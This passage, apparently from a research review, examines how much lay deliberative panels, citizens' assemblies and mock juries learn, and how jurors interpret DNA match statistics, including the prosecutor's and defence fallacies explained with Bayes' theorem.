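The three tests in Kaposvár also separate what people learned at home from what they learned at the event. The average rose from 2.67 correct answers in May to 2.84 on arrival and 3.30 at the end. Herman and Ignácz found that only the second rise was statistically significant. Some participants had not read the brochure or had never received it, which probably partly explains why the first rise was small. Others consulted it during the weekend, so reading may also have contributed to the second rise.

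Participants' answers changed much more than the totals show. According to Herman and Ignácz's tables, participants gained 156 correct answers before the weekend and lost 137, a net gain of 19. During the weekend they gained 131 and lost 81, a net gain of 50. The net gain was larger during the weekend because they lost far fewer correct answers, even though they also gained fewer. Most of the changes before the weekend look like guessing. There was no control group, and Hungary was having a public debate about welfare payments at the time, so we can't isolate what the poll taught in either period.

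In the Danish screening poll, by contrast, nearly all the measurable learning came from the video, before the deliberation began. Muhlberger and Weber (2006), in *Lessons from the Virtual Agora Project*, also concluded that people learned from reading the materials. They brought 568 Pittsburgh residents together for one day, had some of them discuss a policy question and gave others only the information. They found little evidence that discussion affected how much people knew afterwards.

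They also describe an Australian panel whose 12 members knew more after receiving background briefings and questioning experts, but no more after the discussion that followed. Twelve people are too few for this result to be reliable. The nanotechnology students followed the same pattern, with the clearest rise just after reading and no significant increase by the end of the semester. They did not take a test straight after their discussions, so it is unclear whether discussion taught them nothing or taught them enough to make up for what they had forgotten by the end.

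Discussion might add little to these scores because the test questions come from the reading, and people who have all read the same text have few of its facts to teach each other. They may spend the hour on what the facts imply or whose interests matter more, which the test does not cover. Expecting a discussion could also help people learn by making them read more carefully. Comparing people who discuss with people who only read will miss this effect if both groups expected a discussion when they read.

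In a Finnish experiment in November 2006, 135 participants considered whether Finland should build a sixth nuclear power plant. They all read written information, heard a panel of experts and deliberated in small groups. Half of the groups then decided by secret ballot, and the other half had to write a joint statement. Grönlund, Setälä and Herne (2008) used the experiment to study political knowledge, among other outcomes. The design is suited to testing whether people learn more when they have to agree on a text, as the members of a consensus conference do. It cannot separate the effect of reading from that of discussion, since everyone did both.

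The American healthcare trial suggests that a meeting can add to what people learn from reading, since the 2-hour groups gained 4 points more than the people who only read. Those groups had no experts, so expert answers cannot explain the difference. But they reviewed the educational materials together before discussing their case, and a second look at the text might have produced the extra 4 points without any discussion.

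### Learning after the discussion is over

A test on the day may also be too early to measure the effect of discussion. In *Means, Motive, and Opportunity in Becoming Informed About Politics*, Esterling, Neblo and Lazer (2011) waited a week before testing people. In the summer of 2006 they arranged for twelve members of the US House of Representatives to discuss immigration online with small groups of their constituents. Each session lasted 35 minutes, and the constituents then talked among themselves for another 25. The researchers compared 437 people who attended with 528 who received only background reading and 1,257 who received neither.

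On a six-question test a week later, the people who had attended scored 0.36 standard deviations higher than those who had only read, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. Reading alone raised scores by 0.25 standard deviations, so an hour of conversation added at least as much as the text did. Compared with people who had received nothing, those who attended gained the most on a question about how many illegal immigrants live in the United States, where their chance of answering correctly was 20 percentage points higher. The options were far apart, from 100,000 to 96 million, so a rough sense of the magnitude was enough.

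The gain apparently did not come from facts heard during the session. Esterling and colleagues counted how many of the six correct answers came up in each session and found no detectable effect on scores. They think the sessions motivated people to pay attention to the issue elsewhere. People who had attended were 9 percentage points more likely than the readers to have talked about illegal immigration outside the project, and those who had talked about it knew more.

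This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for its second step is weak. Among people who had attended, talking about immigration elsewhere was associated with a knowledge increase of 0.60 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.13. Among people who had only read, the estimate was 0.41, with an interval so wide that the two groups may not differ. The researchers also could not rule out that people read the background material more carefully because they knew they were about to meet their representative. Only 37 percent of those assigned to a session attended one, so all the estimates also depend on a statistical model that accounts for those who did not.

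The result could still reconcile the conflicting findings. In Pittsburgh, people took the test on the same day, before they could follow the subject in the news or argue about it at home. If discussion mainly makes people curious, researchers will find little effect that afternoon and more a week later. A panel that meets over several months would then also have an advantage beyond its hours in session, because members have time to notice the subject elsewhere and come back with questions.

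### What people remember later

Few organisers test their panelists again after the event. The Danish panelists kept most of their new knowledge for a month. The nanotechnology students still knew significantly more at the end of the semester than before they read the text, though in a few cases their scores had fallen since the reading. Esterling and colleagues tested only once after a session, so they found a gain a week later but could not measure how quickly it faded. There is little other follow-up evidence apart from interviews with the Boston panel more than half a year later.

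A late test also measures forgetting and new learning together. Suppose a panelist knows ten relevant facts on the last day, and over the next two months forgets four of them and learns three others from the news. Her score may fall by only one point, though she has forgotten nearly half of what the panel taught her. The net change is the right measure of whether citizens stay informed, but the amount forgotten matters more when deciding how long before a vote to hold the briefing.

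Retention matters most in long processes, where members of an assembly may hear about a subject in January and vote on it in May, using what they still remember.

### Who learns the most

Esterling and colleagues did not find that deliberation widened the gap between people who already knew a lot and people who didn't. People who knew more about politics in general also knew more about immigration at the end, but attending a session raised their scores no more than anyone else's. The estimate of this difference is fairly imprecise, ranging from 0.3 standard deviations in favour of the less knowledgeable to 0.2 in favour of the more knowledgeable, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

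In Pittsburgh, by contrast, Muhlberger and Weber found that socioeconomic factors did predict who learned more. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerned what people already knew about politics. Social position also affects things like how used people are to studying a long text, so a day that depends mostly on reading may favour educated people more than an hour of talking with a politician does. Agency partly offset the socioeconomic disadvantage in Pittsburgh. Muhlberger and Weber use this term for the skills and inclinations that make someone a good decision maker, such as a habit of reflecting on political questions.

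Among the nanotechnology students, those who reported being bored or angry during the exercise did worse on some factual measures, and those who reported being conscientious or open-minded did better. Students who said they had been thinking creatively felt they had learned more, but their scores were not consistently higher or lower. How much students felt they knew often did not correlate significantly with how much they actually knew.

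Some of the differences between individuals' scores are only noise. In Kaposvár, nobody answered all nine questions correctly in any round, and only one person per round answered eight. In the first two rounds that person was a 34-year-old man who had finished vocational school, and in the third it was a 59-year-old woman with a university degree. The man is very unlikely to have become less informed over a weekend of briefings on unemployment, so he probably either made a lucky guess in the earlier rounds or changed a correct answer in the third. With only nine questions, it is risky to name the best-informed member of a panel, let alone to explain why that person learned more.

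### One subject for months or many subjects in a few weekends

Longer processes leave people feeling better informed. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in Oregon, 20 to 24 citizens study one proposal before a public vote and write a summary of the facts and arguments for other voters. Researchers surveyed the 318 members of fifteen of these panels between 2010 and 2018. When asked whether they had learned enough to make an informed decision, members of the five-day panels gave an average of 4.83 out of 5, compared with 4.57 on panels that lasted three and a half days. Members of the longer panels also reported changing their opinions more.

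The comparison is weaker than it looks because the panels differed in more than length. All four five-day panels took place in Oregon in 2010 and 2012, where the official voters' pamphlet carried their summaries. The shorter panels came later, and most were pilots without official status. Panelists may learn more when their work reaches every voter in the state. The comparison also relies on panelists' ratings of their own learning, not test scores.

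Citizens' assemblies have far more time, but some also have far more to cover. The assembly on electoral reform in British Columbia met for 26 days, perhaps 150 to 180 hours, on the single question of how the province should elect its legislature. The subject is technical but limited, because there are only a few families of voting systems. A member who has learned how each one turns votes into seats can work through the same election under all of them. *The Scope of Climate Assemblies* (Elstub, Carrick and colleagues, 2021) reports that two assemblies on electoral systems each had six weekends set aside for learning and six more for deliberation.

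Elstub and colleagues contrast this with Climate Assembly UK, whose 108 members met over six weekends in 2020 to consider how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, a goal that involves transport, heating, farming, diet, shopping and electricity generation. Most of the learning took place in the first two weekends. To cover all the topics, the organisers randomly divided the members into three groups for most of the second weekend and all of the third. One group studied travel, another homes, and the third shopping, food and land use. Members heard only short presentations on the other groups' work, though they could watch recordings.

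The researchers said this compromised learning. Members described long and exhausting days, some with tasks that continued over dinner. Some felt overwhelmed by the amount of information, the pace and the jargon, and said at the third weekend that they had not had time to digest the first two. Expert witnesses also worried about fitting their material into the time. Subjects such as freight transport and tidal power were dropped from the programme. One member objected to reports that the assembly supported a recommendation on heating, saying "I've not had any information about what to do in the home".

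The survey results are less clear. The share of members who strongly agreed that they had learned a lot from the speakers fell from 59 percent after the first weekend to 53 percent after the second and 47 percent after the third, though about 90 percent still agreed at least somewhat. Elstub and colleagues take this to mean that learning decreased as the assembly went on. But the third weekend was mainly for deliberation and voting, so members would naturally learn less from speakers then. People also learn fastest at the beginning of almost any course, whether its subject is broad or narrow. The members' comments are better evidence that breadth was the problem. So is the organisers' decision to restrict some votes to the group that had studied the topic, because they reasoned that the others did not know enough to vote.

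Splitting an assembly into topic groups gives each member a chance to understand one part properly, and the assembly as a whole may then know more than if everyone had skimmed everything. But members may miss how the topics affect each other. If the travel group recommends electric cars and the homes group recommends electric heating, both will add to demand for electricity on the same winter evenings, and someone who has studied only one of the topics has no particular reason to notice. Elstub and colleagues found that the coordination of the recommendations did suffer.

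Narrowing the subject does not guarantee enough time. *Assessing the effectiveness of climate assemblies* (2025) reports that organisers of an assembly in Riga, Latvia, sometimes compressed complex material because of time pressure, even though the assembly dealt mainly with flooding and how the city should prepare for it. The paper also notes that evaluators of climate assemblies tend to improvise their methods and focus on whether participants were satisfied. This is a pity, because assemblies are the only format long enough to show the effect of a hundred hours of study. A short factual test on all three topics, given to each of the three groups in the British assembly, would have shown how much members learned about their own topic and how little they knew about the others.

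### Do extra hours bring less and less?

The table below lists panels whose members took a test of several questions, in rough order of how long they spent deliberating. The Danish figures cover all 13 questions, and those for the forum on AI chatbots are averages across its four countries.

| Panel | Time | Subject | Material | Before | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US healthcare trial, reading only | 1 hour | Medical evidence | Plain-language text | 40% | 48% |
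| US healthcare trial, shortest panels | 2 hours plus reading | Medical evidence | Same text, one case study | 40% | 52% |
| Danish screening poll | 5 hours plus video | Breast cancer screening | 20-minute video, fact sheet | 40% | 66% |
| Manchester | 11 hours | Crime and the courts | Briefing booklet | 53% | 71% |
| Kaposvár | One weekend | Regional unemployment | Brochure | 30% | 37% |
| AI forum | One weekend | AI chatbots | Briefing materials | 36% | 44% |
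| US healthcare trial, longest panels | 20 hours plus reading | Medical evidence | Same text, five case studies | 36% | 53% |
| Technology forum, 2008 | 42 to 46 hours | Human enhancement | 61-page briefing | 66% | 88% |

The panel with the most hours has the highest score, but it also started highest, and most of its six test questions were about the meanings of words. The panels that lasted about a weekend had final scores between 37 and 71 percent. Differences in subject and test therefore account for at least as much of the variation as time does, so a curve drawn through these rows would show very little about the effect of time.

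The healthcare trial is the only one in the table in which the subject and test stay the same, and its panels do seem to have gained less from each additional hour. Including the hour of reading, the shortest panels spent three hours and closed 21 percent of the gap between their starting score and full marks. If every further three hours had closed another 21 percent of the remaining gap, the longest panels would have reached about 88 percent after 21 hours, but they reached only 53 percent.

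That is a steep decline, but panelists in the 5-hour and 6-hour formats scored below those in the 2-hour one, so scores did not rise steadily with time. The extra hours went mostly to case studies and experts, and a discussion of hospital quality is unlikely to improve recall of a text about medical research. Returns may diminish quickly for knowledge of the facts in a briefing and much more slowly for the ability to apply them, which none of these tests measured well. An organiser who needs panelists to know a particular fact, such as how many women screening harms for each one it saves, would probably do better to test them on it halfway through and review it than to add another day.

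## What mock juries understand of scientific evidence

Mock juries let researchers study whether panelists can use a fact they know, which a recall test cannot show. A researcher films one trial and shows it to dozens of groups, so they all hear the same testimony. Because she wrote the testimony, she knows the correct interpretation. She can test jurors before and after they deliberate, and she can give a checklist or notebook to only some of the juries.

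### A robbery and two hairs

In late 2003, American researchers ran a mock-jury study with 480 residents of Wilmington, Delaware, who had answered a jury summons but whom the court did not need that day. The participants formed 60 juries of eight, watched a filmed trial of about 70 minutes, and deliberated until they agreed or gave up (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, *Science in the Jury Box*, 2007).

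In the film, which adapts a real Connecticut case, a masked man robs a bank and drops a blue sweatshirt as he flees. The police find two hairs in its hood, and an FBI laboratory finds that their mitochondrial DNA matches the defendant's. People inherit mitochondrial DNA, which lies outside the cell nucleus, only from their mothers. Everyone in the same maternal line shares it, as do some strangers, so it identifies people less precisely than nuclear DNA. But it can be tested in samples too small for nuclear DNA testing.

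The two experts agree on the match but disagree about how many other men would match. The FBI's expert found the sequence in none of the 5,071 men in his database. He puts its frequency at 1 in 5,072, which means about 6 of the town's white men would have it. The defence expert objects that this estimate ignores heteroplasmy, a condition in which one person carries two versions of the sequence, usually differing at a single position. To allow for it, the FBI does not rule a man out over a difference at one position. Nine men in the database differed from the hairs at only one position, so the FBI could not have ruled them out. Counting them gives a frequency of 10 in 5,072, or about 57 men.

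Jurors took an eight-question test after the film and again after deliberating. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question | Before deliberation | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear DNA identifies people better than mitochondrial DNA | 89 | 89 |
| Mitochondria are not inside the cell nucleus | 70 | 67 |
| A match means the same sequence in two samples | 59 | 67 |
| The analysis compares about 600 positions | 58 | 69 |
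| What heteroplasmy is | 68 | 69 |
| The order of the sequence matters | 84 | 83 |
| Mitochondrial DNA does not come from both parents | 84 | 89 |
| The match is not "completely irrelevant" just because other people could match | 51 | 51 |

The jurors' average score rose from 5.6 to 5.8 correct answers, a normalized gain of about 0.08. This gain reflects only what happened between the two tests, mainly the deliberation. Nobody tested the jurors before the film, so the study cannot show how much they learned from the testimony. Education made a bigger difference to scores than deliberation did. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025), a review by one of the researchers, reports that the jurors with less schooling gained the most from discussion.

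The best evidence of understanding comes from a misleading detail planted in the mock trial. The defendant mentions a half-brother who lives nearby and has the same father but a different mother. Neither the lawyers nor the experts point out that he would not be expected to share the defendant's mitochondrial DNA. After deliberation, 90 percent of jurors knew that the hairs' DNA could not have come from such a brother. All but three juries mentioned him, and one juror explained that "his brother's out of the question because he wasn't maternal". These jurors had applied a fact to a case that nobody had worked through for them, which most tests of lay panels do not require. However, the inference was simple, and the jurors were tested after hearing each other's reasoning.

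The prosecutor argues that heteroplasmy is irrelevant because the defendant does not have it. This is wrong because what matters is how many other men the laboratory would have failed to rule out. About two-thirds of jurors correctly answered that heteroplasmy still mattered, but the recordings show several of them accepting the prosecutor's argument. One said that it "kind of washes away a lot of the defense case". Because people can guess the answer to a true-false question, the result may overstate how well jurors understood this point.

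Some wrong answers, though, came from reasonable doubts. Both experts' figures imply that the test would rule out more than 99 percent of men, but only 69 percent of jurors agreed. Kaye, Hans and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in the Jury Box*, note that some jurors distrusted the database, which the FBI's expert had admitted was not a random sample. One juror objected that it was also too small. Even if nobody in a random sample of 5,071 people had the sequence, its true frequency could be as high as about 3 in 5,071, at the usual 95 percent confidence. At that frequency, 17 men would match instead of 6, so the juror was right to question the FBI's figure, although the test would still rule out more than 99.9 percent of men.

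*Science in the jury box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2011), the journal version, calls the jurors' comprehension "moderately good". That seems fair for the biology, but the jurors had much more trouble working out what a match implied about guilt.

### What a match proves

Suppose a DNA profile occurs in one person in 10,000, and the police find it at a crime scene in a city of a million people. About 100 innocent residents will match by chance. If a database search finds one matching resident and the police have no other evidence against him, he is one of about 101 people who could have left the sample, so the chance that he did is about 1 percent.

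The prosecutor's fallacy is to reason that because an innocent person has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching, a person who matches has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being innocent, and is therefore 99.99 percent likely to be guilty. This confuses two probabilities. It is the same mistake as inferring that nearly all Spanish speakers are citizens of Peru because nearly all citizens of Peru speak Spanish.

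The defence attorney's fallacy is the opposite error of treating a match as worthless because 100 other people also match. The match has still cut the number of possible suspects from a million to about 101, and other evidence may rule out nearly all of them.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how to combine the match with everything else. If the laboratory makes no mistakes and whoever left the sample is guilty, then

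$$\text{odds of guilt after the match} = \frac{\text{odds of guilt before the match}}{\text{frequency of the profile}}$$

For a profile with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Chance of guilt on the other evidence | Chance of guilt after the match |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.99% |

The fallacious answer is therefore correct only when the other evidence already makes guilt as likely as innocence. If a laboratory also wrongly reported a match once in every 1,000 comparisons (an invented rate), an innocent person would have about a 1 in 900 chance of a reported match, and the rarity of the profile would hardly affect that chance.

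### How often people make these errors

Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, named both fallacies and ran two experiments on them. In one, 144 students read about a robber in a ski mask. They estimated the chance that a suspect was guilty, learned that his hair matched a hair found in the mask, and estimated again. Half read that there was "only a two percent chance" of a match if he was innocent. The others read that 2 percent of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million.

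The two descriptions contain the same information, but 22 percent of students who read the first committed the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 4 percent of those who read the second. The opposite error was more common with the second description (17 percent against 8 percent), though this difference could be due to chance. The average estimate of the probability of guilt was 72 percent with the first description and 53 percent with the second.

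These counts are approximate. Thompson and Schumann counted a student as having committed the prosecutor's fallacy if her final estimate was exactly 98 percent. But a student who began at 50 percent should have reached 98 percent by correct reasoning, and one who reasoned fallaciously and then rounded down to 95 would have been missed.

In the other experiment, 73 students read arguments for both fallacies. A murder suspect had the same blood type as the killer, one found in 1 percent of people, and a detective had put the chance of the suspect's guilt at 10 percent before learning this. Of the students, 68.5 percent thought the defence's argument was correct and 28.8 percent thought the prosecution's was. Only 22 percent recognised that both were wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the detective should have raised his estimate to 92 percent, but the students' average answer was 28 percent. These students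 mostly gave the numbers too little weight, whereas courts have worried that numbers will overwhelm jurors. Lawyers can exploit either error, and *The Prosecutor’s Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) notes that defence attorneys have also used the prosecutor's fallacy to argue that their clients are innocent.

The students judged alone, from short written summaries, whereas the Wilmington jurors watched a trial and deliberated. Kaye and colleagues asked these jurors about both errors. After the trial but before deliberating, 48 percent agreed that the DNA evidence showed "about a 1% chance" that someone other than the defendant committed the crime. Almost as many, 47 percent, agreed with an almost opposite reading, that it showed only a 1 in 57 chance that the defendant committed it.

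The 48 percent overstates how many jurors committed the prosecutor's fallacy, because a juror who thought the other evidence made the chance of guilt 50 percent could reach about 1 percent by sound reasoning. Kaye and colleagues estimated the true rate by comparing two groups. Among jurors who accepted that the test ruled out at least 99 percent of people, 55 percent agreed with the 1 percent statement. Among those who did not accept this, and so had no 1 percent figure to misuse, 39 percent agreed. The difference between the groups gives an estimate of 16 percent.

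That subtraction probably understates how many jurors committed the fallacy. If a share t of the jurors who accepted the 99 percent figure committed it, only the remaining 1 − t would have had to reach the 1 percent statement some other way. Then 0.55 = t + 0.39(1 − t), which makes t about 26 percent. The standard correction for guessing on a test works the same way. Both estimates assume that the two groups would otherwise have answered alike, which Kaye and colleagues admit is a big assumption.

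The opposite error was more common, with 40 percent agreeing that the match was entirely worthless because other people could also have left the hairs. Kaye and colleagues cite rates of 7 to 17 percent in earlier experiments, but in this film the defence attorney explicitly argued for the fallacy, while the prosecutor did not suggest the one that favoured his side. The recordings are also more encouraging than the questionnaire, because jurors rarely called the match worthless in discussion. More often they said that 57 possible men left a reasonable doubt, which is a defensible view. One juror informally applied the reasoning behind Bayes' theorem when he replied that those 57 men would not all have the robber's height, weight and scarred face.

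Good arguments of this kind did not correct the errors overall. The share of jurors who rejected the defence attorney's fallacy was 51 percent both before and after deliberation, and the share who rejected the 1 percent statement fell from 43 to 32 percent. Part of that fall may reflect growing confidence in the whole case against the defendant, since jurors' average estimate of his guilt rose from 69 to 75 percent. Discussion slightly improved jurors' knowledge of the biology, but there is no sign that it taught them how to interpret the match.

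### Notes, questions, checklists and notebooks

The researchers randomly assigned ten juries to each of six conditions. The checklist took jurors through the DNA evidence step by step, from whether the robber wore the sweatshirt to how many local men could have left the hairs. The notebook contained the experts' slides, a glossary, a list of witnesses, the checklist and blank paper. Jurors who could ask questions sent them in writing to a DNA expert, who answered remotely. Scores are out of eight.

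| Aids | Before deliberation | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 5.77 |
| Notes | 5.60 | 5.44 |
| Notes and questions | 5.51 | 5.73 |
| Notes and checklist | 5.58 | 5.90 |
| Notes and notebook | 5.88 | 6.00 |
| All four | 5.60 | 6.14 |

No group did significantly better than the juries without aids. Juries with a checklist, a notebook or all four aids did better than those that could only take notes, partly because the note-takers' scores happened to fall. The researchers compared the groups in several ways, and only some of the comparisons favoured the aids. At best, all four aids together raised scores by about a third of a question.

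*Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005), a summary of the experiment by its funder, the National Institute of Justice, is more positive. It reports that jurors who used the checklist or notebook significantly outperformed those who had them but did not use them. That comparison is weaker evidence because jurors who choose to use these aids may already be more diligent.

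Jurors also used the aids less than the organisers had hoped. Most said they had looked at the checklist, but only two of the 20 juries that had one tried to work through it together, and both gave up about halfway. Only 22 percent of the jurors allowed to ask questions asked one. Most of the others said they had no need to, although many must have answered some test questions wrong. The trial was short, and jurors might ask more questions in one that lasted several days.

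The checklist also left out the step that jurors found hardest. It included questions about how many men could have left the hairs and then how likely it was that the defendant had, but didn't explain how to get from the first answer to the second. The National Institute of Justice recommends that lawyers and experts show jurors a simple way to combine DNA evidence with the rest of the case. A table like the one above, showing the chances before and after a match, could do this.

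### Noticing a flawed study

An expert may also present badly designed research, and jurors then have to notice a flaw that the expert does not want to mention. Many jurors lack the background to do this. Hans cites a national survey in which only 60 percent of American adults could identify the value of a control group.

In an experiment by Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera, members of the public read testimony based on either good or poor research, and some also read testimony from an opposing expert. Participants noticed some difference between the good and the poor research. The opposing expert made them more sceptical of both but did not help them notice the difference more.

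Suppose jurors rate a sound study 7 out of 10 and a flawed one 5. If an opposing expert lowers the ratings to 5 and 3, both studies lose influence, but jurors are no better at telling them apart. An expert who helped them do so would leave the sound study at 7 and lower the flawed one to 2.

In an earlier experiment by Kovera and colleagues, cross-examination did not make students more sensitive to flaws in an expert's research either.

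More recent experiments found that opposing experts can persuade jurors. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett reported in 2021 that a defence expert could neutralise fingerprint evidence by saying that the print was too poor to judge or excluded the defendant. An expert who discussed methods and error rates had less effect. In a 2024 experiment by Garrett and others, however, an expert who explained the limits of research on matching bullets to guns reduced the impact of the prosecution's testimony. These results show that a rebuttal can lower jurors' confidence, but to show that jurors understood it, an experiment would also have to test the same rebuttal against strong evidence, where it ought not to persuade them.

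Jurors' wishes can also affect how they judge research. In a well-known study that Hans describes, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, only one of which found that executions deter crime. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing, and the two sides disagreed more after reading about both.

### Judges agree with juries, but they err too

Defenders of the jury reply that verdicts are usually sound even when jurors' understanding is patchy. For a 1966 book, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided the cases before them. The judges agreed with the jury in 78 percent of both criminal and civil trials. Later studies also found substantial agreement. When judge and jury disagree in criminal cases, the jury is usually the one that acquits, apparently because jurors demand more evidence.

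Chance could account for much of the 78 percent agreement. If judges would convict in 80 percent of cases and juries in 70 percent (invented figures), they would agree 62 percent of the time even if each decided at random at those rates. Hans's observation that judges and juries disagree about as often in complex trials as in simple ones is stronger evidence that jurors understand the material. If judges could follow the complex trials and jurors could not, they should disagree more often in those trials.

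But judges may misunderstand the same evidence. Hans cites a finding that only about 7 percent of federal judges studied science or technology at college, and experiments in which judges relied on many of the same mental shortcuts as other people. In another study, state judges and law students rated research on the death penalty more highly when its results matched their own opinions. If the same expert misleads both judge and jury, they will agree on the wrong verdict. Comparing juries with judges is still a fair defence of the jury as an institution, because the usual alternative to a jury is a judge.

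Richard Lempert examined 13 complex trials that scholars or journalists had studied closely and, according to Hans, rated 11 of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible. In one trade secrets case, the chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors, but nearly all of them favoured a sensible verdict because a fair decision did not depend on the chemistry. Jurors can therefore reach a good verdict despite understanding the science poorly, at least when the difficult science is not central to the case.

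In a trial about asbestos, the plaintiffs' expert testified that the lung disease asbestosis gets worse over time. The jury awarded damages on the assumption that every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest one. The disease varies between patients, but the defence called nobody to explain this. The jurors understood the testimony and reasoned sensibly from it, but reached the wrong answer because they lacked this fact.

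### What carries over to policy panels

A policy panel can make the asbestos jury's mistake whenever its briefing omits something important, and a test based on the briefing will not reveal the mistake. Panelists can often choose experts and ask follow-up questions, which gives them more ways to find the gap than most jurors have. Real jurors make fairly good use of the chance to question experts. Hans describes a study of 50 civil trials in Arizona in which jurors asked experts 257 questions. A third were about causes, and fewer than 6 percent were about the experts' credentials or experience.

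The confusion behind the prosecutor's fallacy can also arise outside a courtroom. Suppose a government asks a panel about software that flags every fraudulent benefit claim but also 1 percent of honest ones. If 100 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, the software flags those 100 and another 999 honest claims, so only about 9 percent of the flagged claims are fraudulent. Panelists who hear only that 1 percent of honest claims are wrongly flagged may well assume that about 99 percent of flagged claims are fraudulent. Organisers can make this mistake less likely by giving the numbers of people, as in Thompson and Schumann's second description, but they should also explain why a flag is still some evidence of fraud.

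Reassuring findings about jury verdicts apply less well to policy panels. A jury decides whether something happened, usually by choosing between two answers, and follows legal rules for cases of doubt. A juror in a criminal trial who cannot follow the DNA evidence can vote to acquit, which is a proper response to uncertainty under those rules. A policy panel often has no such safe default. Its members may be unable to tell whether a new drug or reactor is dangerous, but recommending delay may also lead to deaths. To choose, they need at least a rough idea of the size of both risks.

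## Whether this depth is enough to judge a technology's outcomes

Suppose a government asks a lay panel whether to release mosquitoes with a gene drive, an engineered genetic change that spreads through a wild population, to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria. Panelists have to know which effects are possible. Fewer people would fall ill, but some fish and birds might lose a source of food, and the mosquitoes would spread to neighboring countries. They also need a rough idea of how large and likely each effect is, whom it would affect, and how sure the experts are.

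A simple formula shows how these fit together. If effect i has probability p and size s, and the panelist gives each unit of it a weight w, positive for benefits and negative for harms, then

$$\text{value of going ahead} = \sum_i p_i \, s_i \, w_i$$

Experts can estimate p and s, and their uncertainty determines how far to trust the sum. The weights are the panelist's own, and they may depend on who gets hurt. Tests of lay panels have covered these requirements very unevenly:

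| What a panelist needs to know | Results so far |
|---|---|
| Which effects are possible | After the Danish screening poll, 91 percent knew that screening leads to unnecessary treatment for some women |
| How large and likely they are | In the same poll, 21 to 34 percent gave an acceptable answer to each numerical question |
| Who bears them | Hardly tested, though lay people often ask experts about it |
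| How sure the experts are | About two-thirds of the Wilmington mock jurors saw that a known weakness of the DNA test still mattered |

### Why it might be enough

The philosopher John Dewey wrote in 1927 that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. On this view, panelists need to understand a technology's consequences but can leave its mechanisms to others. Someone can decide whether fewer malaria deaths are worth the loss of a fish species without knowing how a gene drive copies itself. The argument works well for technologies that people already live with, but nobody has experienced the consequences of a new one yet, so they can only be predicted.

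A second argument that this depth is enough is that panelists can rely on the experts' knowledge. The political scientist Arthur Lupia considers a voter competent if she reaches the conclusion she would have reached with the best available information, however she got there. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Political Knowledge* groups him with Samuel Popkin and others who think people make up for what they don't know with shortcuts, such as following a party they trust. Lay panelists have better shortcuts than most voters because they hear experts disagree in person. If the designer of the gene drive and its fiercest critic both say that it will cross the border, a panelist can reasonably believe it without understanding the genetics.

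Fishkin and Luskin argue more modestly that a weekend of deliberation produces considered opinions, not experts. These opinions are close to what the public would think if everyone had the same chance to learn about the subject and discuss it. Two signs of a considered opinion are that it is stable and that it fits with the person's other opinions. On stability, Muhlberger and Weber cite surveys in which people who knew more about politics gave less variable answers over time. Jensen and colleagues checked both signs in the Danish poll by correlating panelists' opinions across four questionnaires and with each other. The share of panelists whose recommendation matched their own stated standards did rise. But neither sign shows that an opinion rests on correct facts, since a panelist who wrongly believes that screening saves 40 lives per 1,000 women can support it consistently for years.

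Panelists' errors may also cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each of 15 people independently has a 60 percent chance of choosing the better of two options, the majority will choose it 79 percent of the time. With 101 people, that rises to about 98 percent. The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends democracy more broadly on the grounds that many different minds together can outperform a few clever ones. If this is right, a panel's verdict can be much more reliable than one would expect from its members' test scores.

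### Why it might not be

Condorcet's result works just as well in reverse. If each person has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority of 15 is right 21 percent of the time and the majority of 101 about 2 percent. Something similar happens with estimates. If every panelist's estimate contains a shared error b and an independent error of typical size σ, the typical error of the average of n panelists is

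$$\sqrt{b^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

Averaging panelists' estimates reduces their independent errors but not an error they all share. In an invented example, 16 panelists estimate how many deaths a technology will prevent, and their independent errors are typically 8 deaths. With no shared error, their average will typically be off by 2. If they all start with an impression that is 6 deaths too high, it will typically be off by 6.3, and adding a thousand panelists will not get it below 6. The Sheffield women had a shared error of this kind, since 78 percent overestimated how many deaths screening prevents. Deliberation could remove such an error, but Sunstein and Hastie warn that groups can also amplify their members' shared mistakes.

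Panelists' poor knowledge of the magnitudes is a more direct problem. Most of the Danish panelists got the numbers wrong on the test, even though they probably had the fact sheet at hand. In principle, panelists don't need to memorise numbers, because they can look them up when they decide. But these panelists either didn't look or couldn't find the right figure, and in both cases it is hard to believe that the figure guided their recommendation.

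Panelists also cannot use a fact that nobody has told them, as the jury in the asbestos trial found. Hearing both sides helps only if the two sides make different mistakes. Through the 1990s, many doctors believed that hormone therapy after menopause protected women from heart disease. A large American trial published in 2002 found no such protection and, if anything, a slightly higher risk. A panel convened in 1998 could have questioned many cardiologists and still reached the wrong answer. Shared interests can also lead experts to make the same mistakes. The people who know the most about a new technology often work on it, and may disagree about details while all wanting it to go ahead. Relying on these experts also assumes that a panelist can check a plan she could not have drawn up herself.

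Ahlstrom-Vij uses the term "traditionalists" for people who think public ignorance harms democracy, and cites the philosopher Jason Brennan and the legal scholar Ilya Somin as examples. Their arguments concern ordinary voters, who have had no briefing, so the arguments apply to lay panels only to the extent that panelists remain ignorant after being briefed.

### Would the verdict change if panelists knew more?

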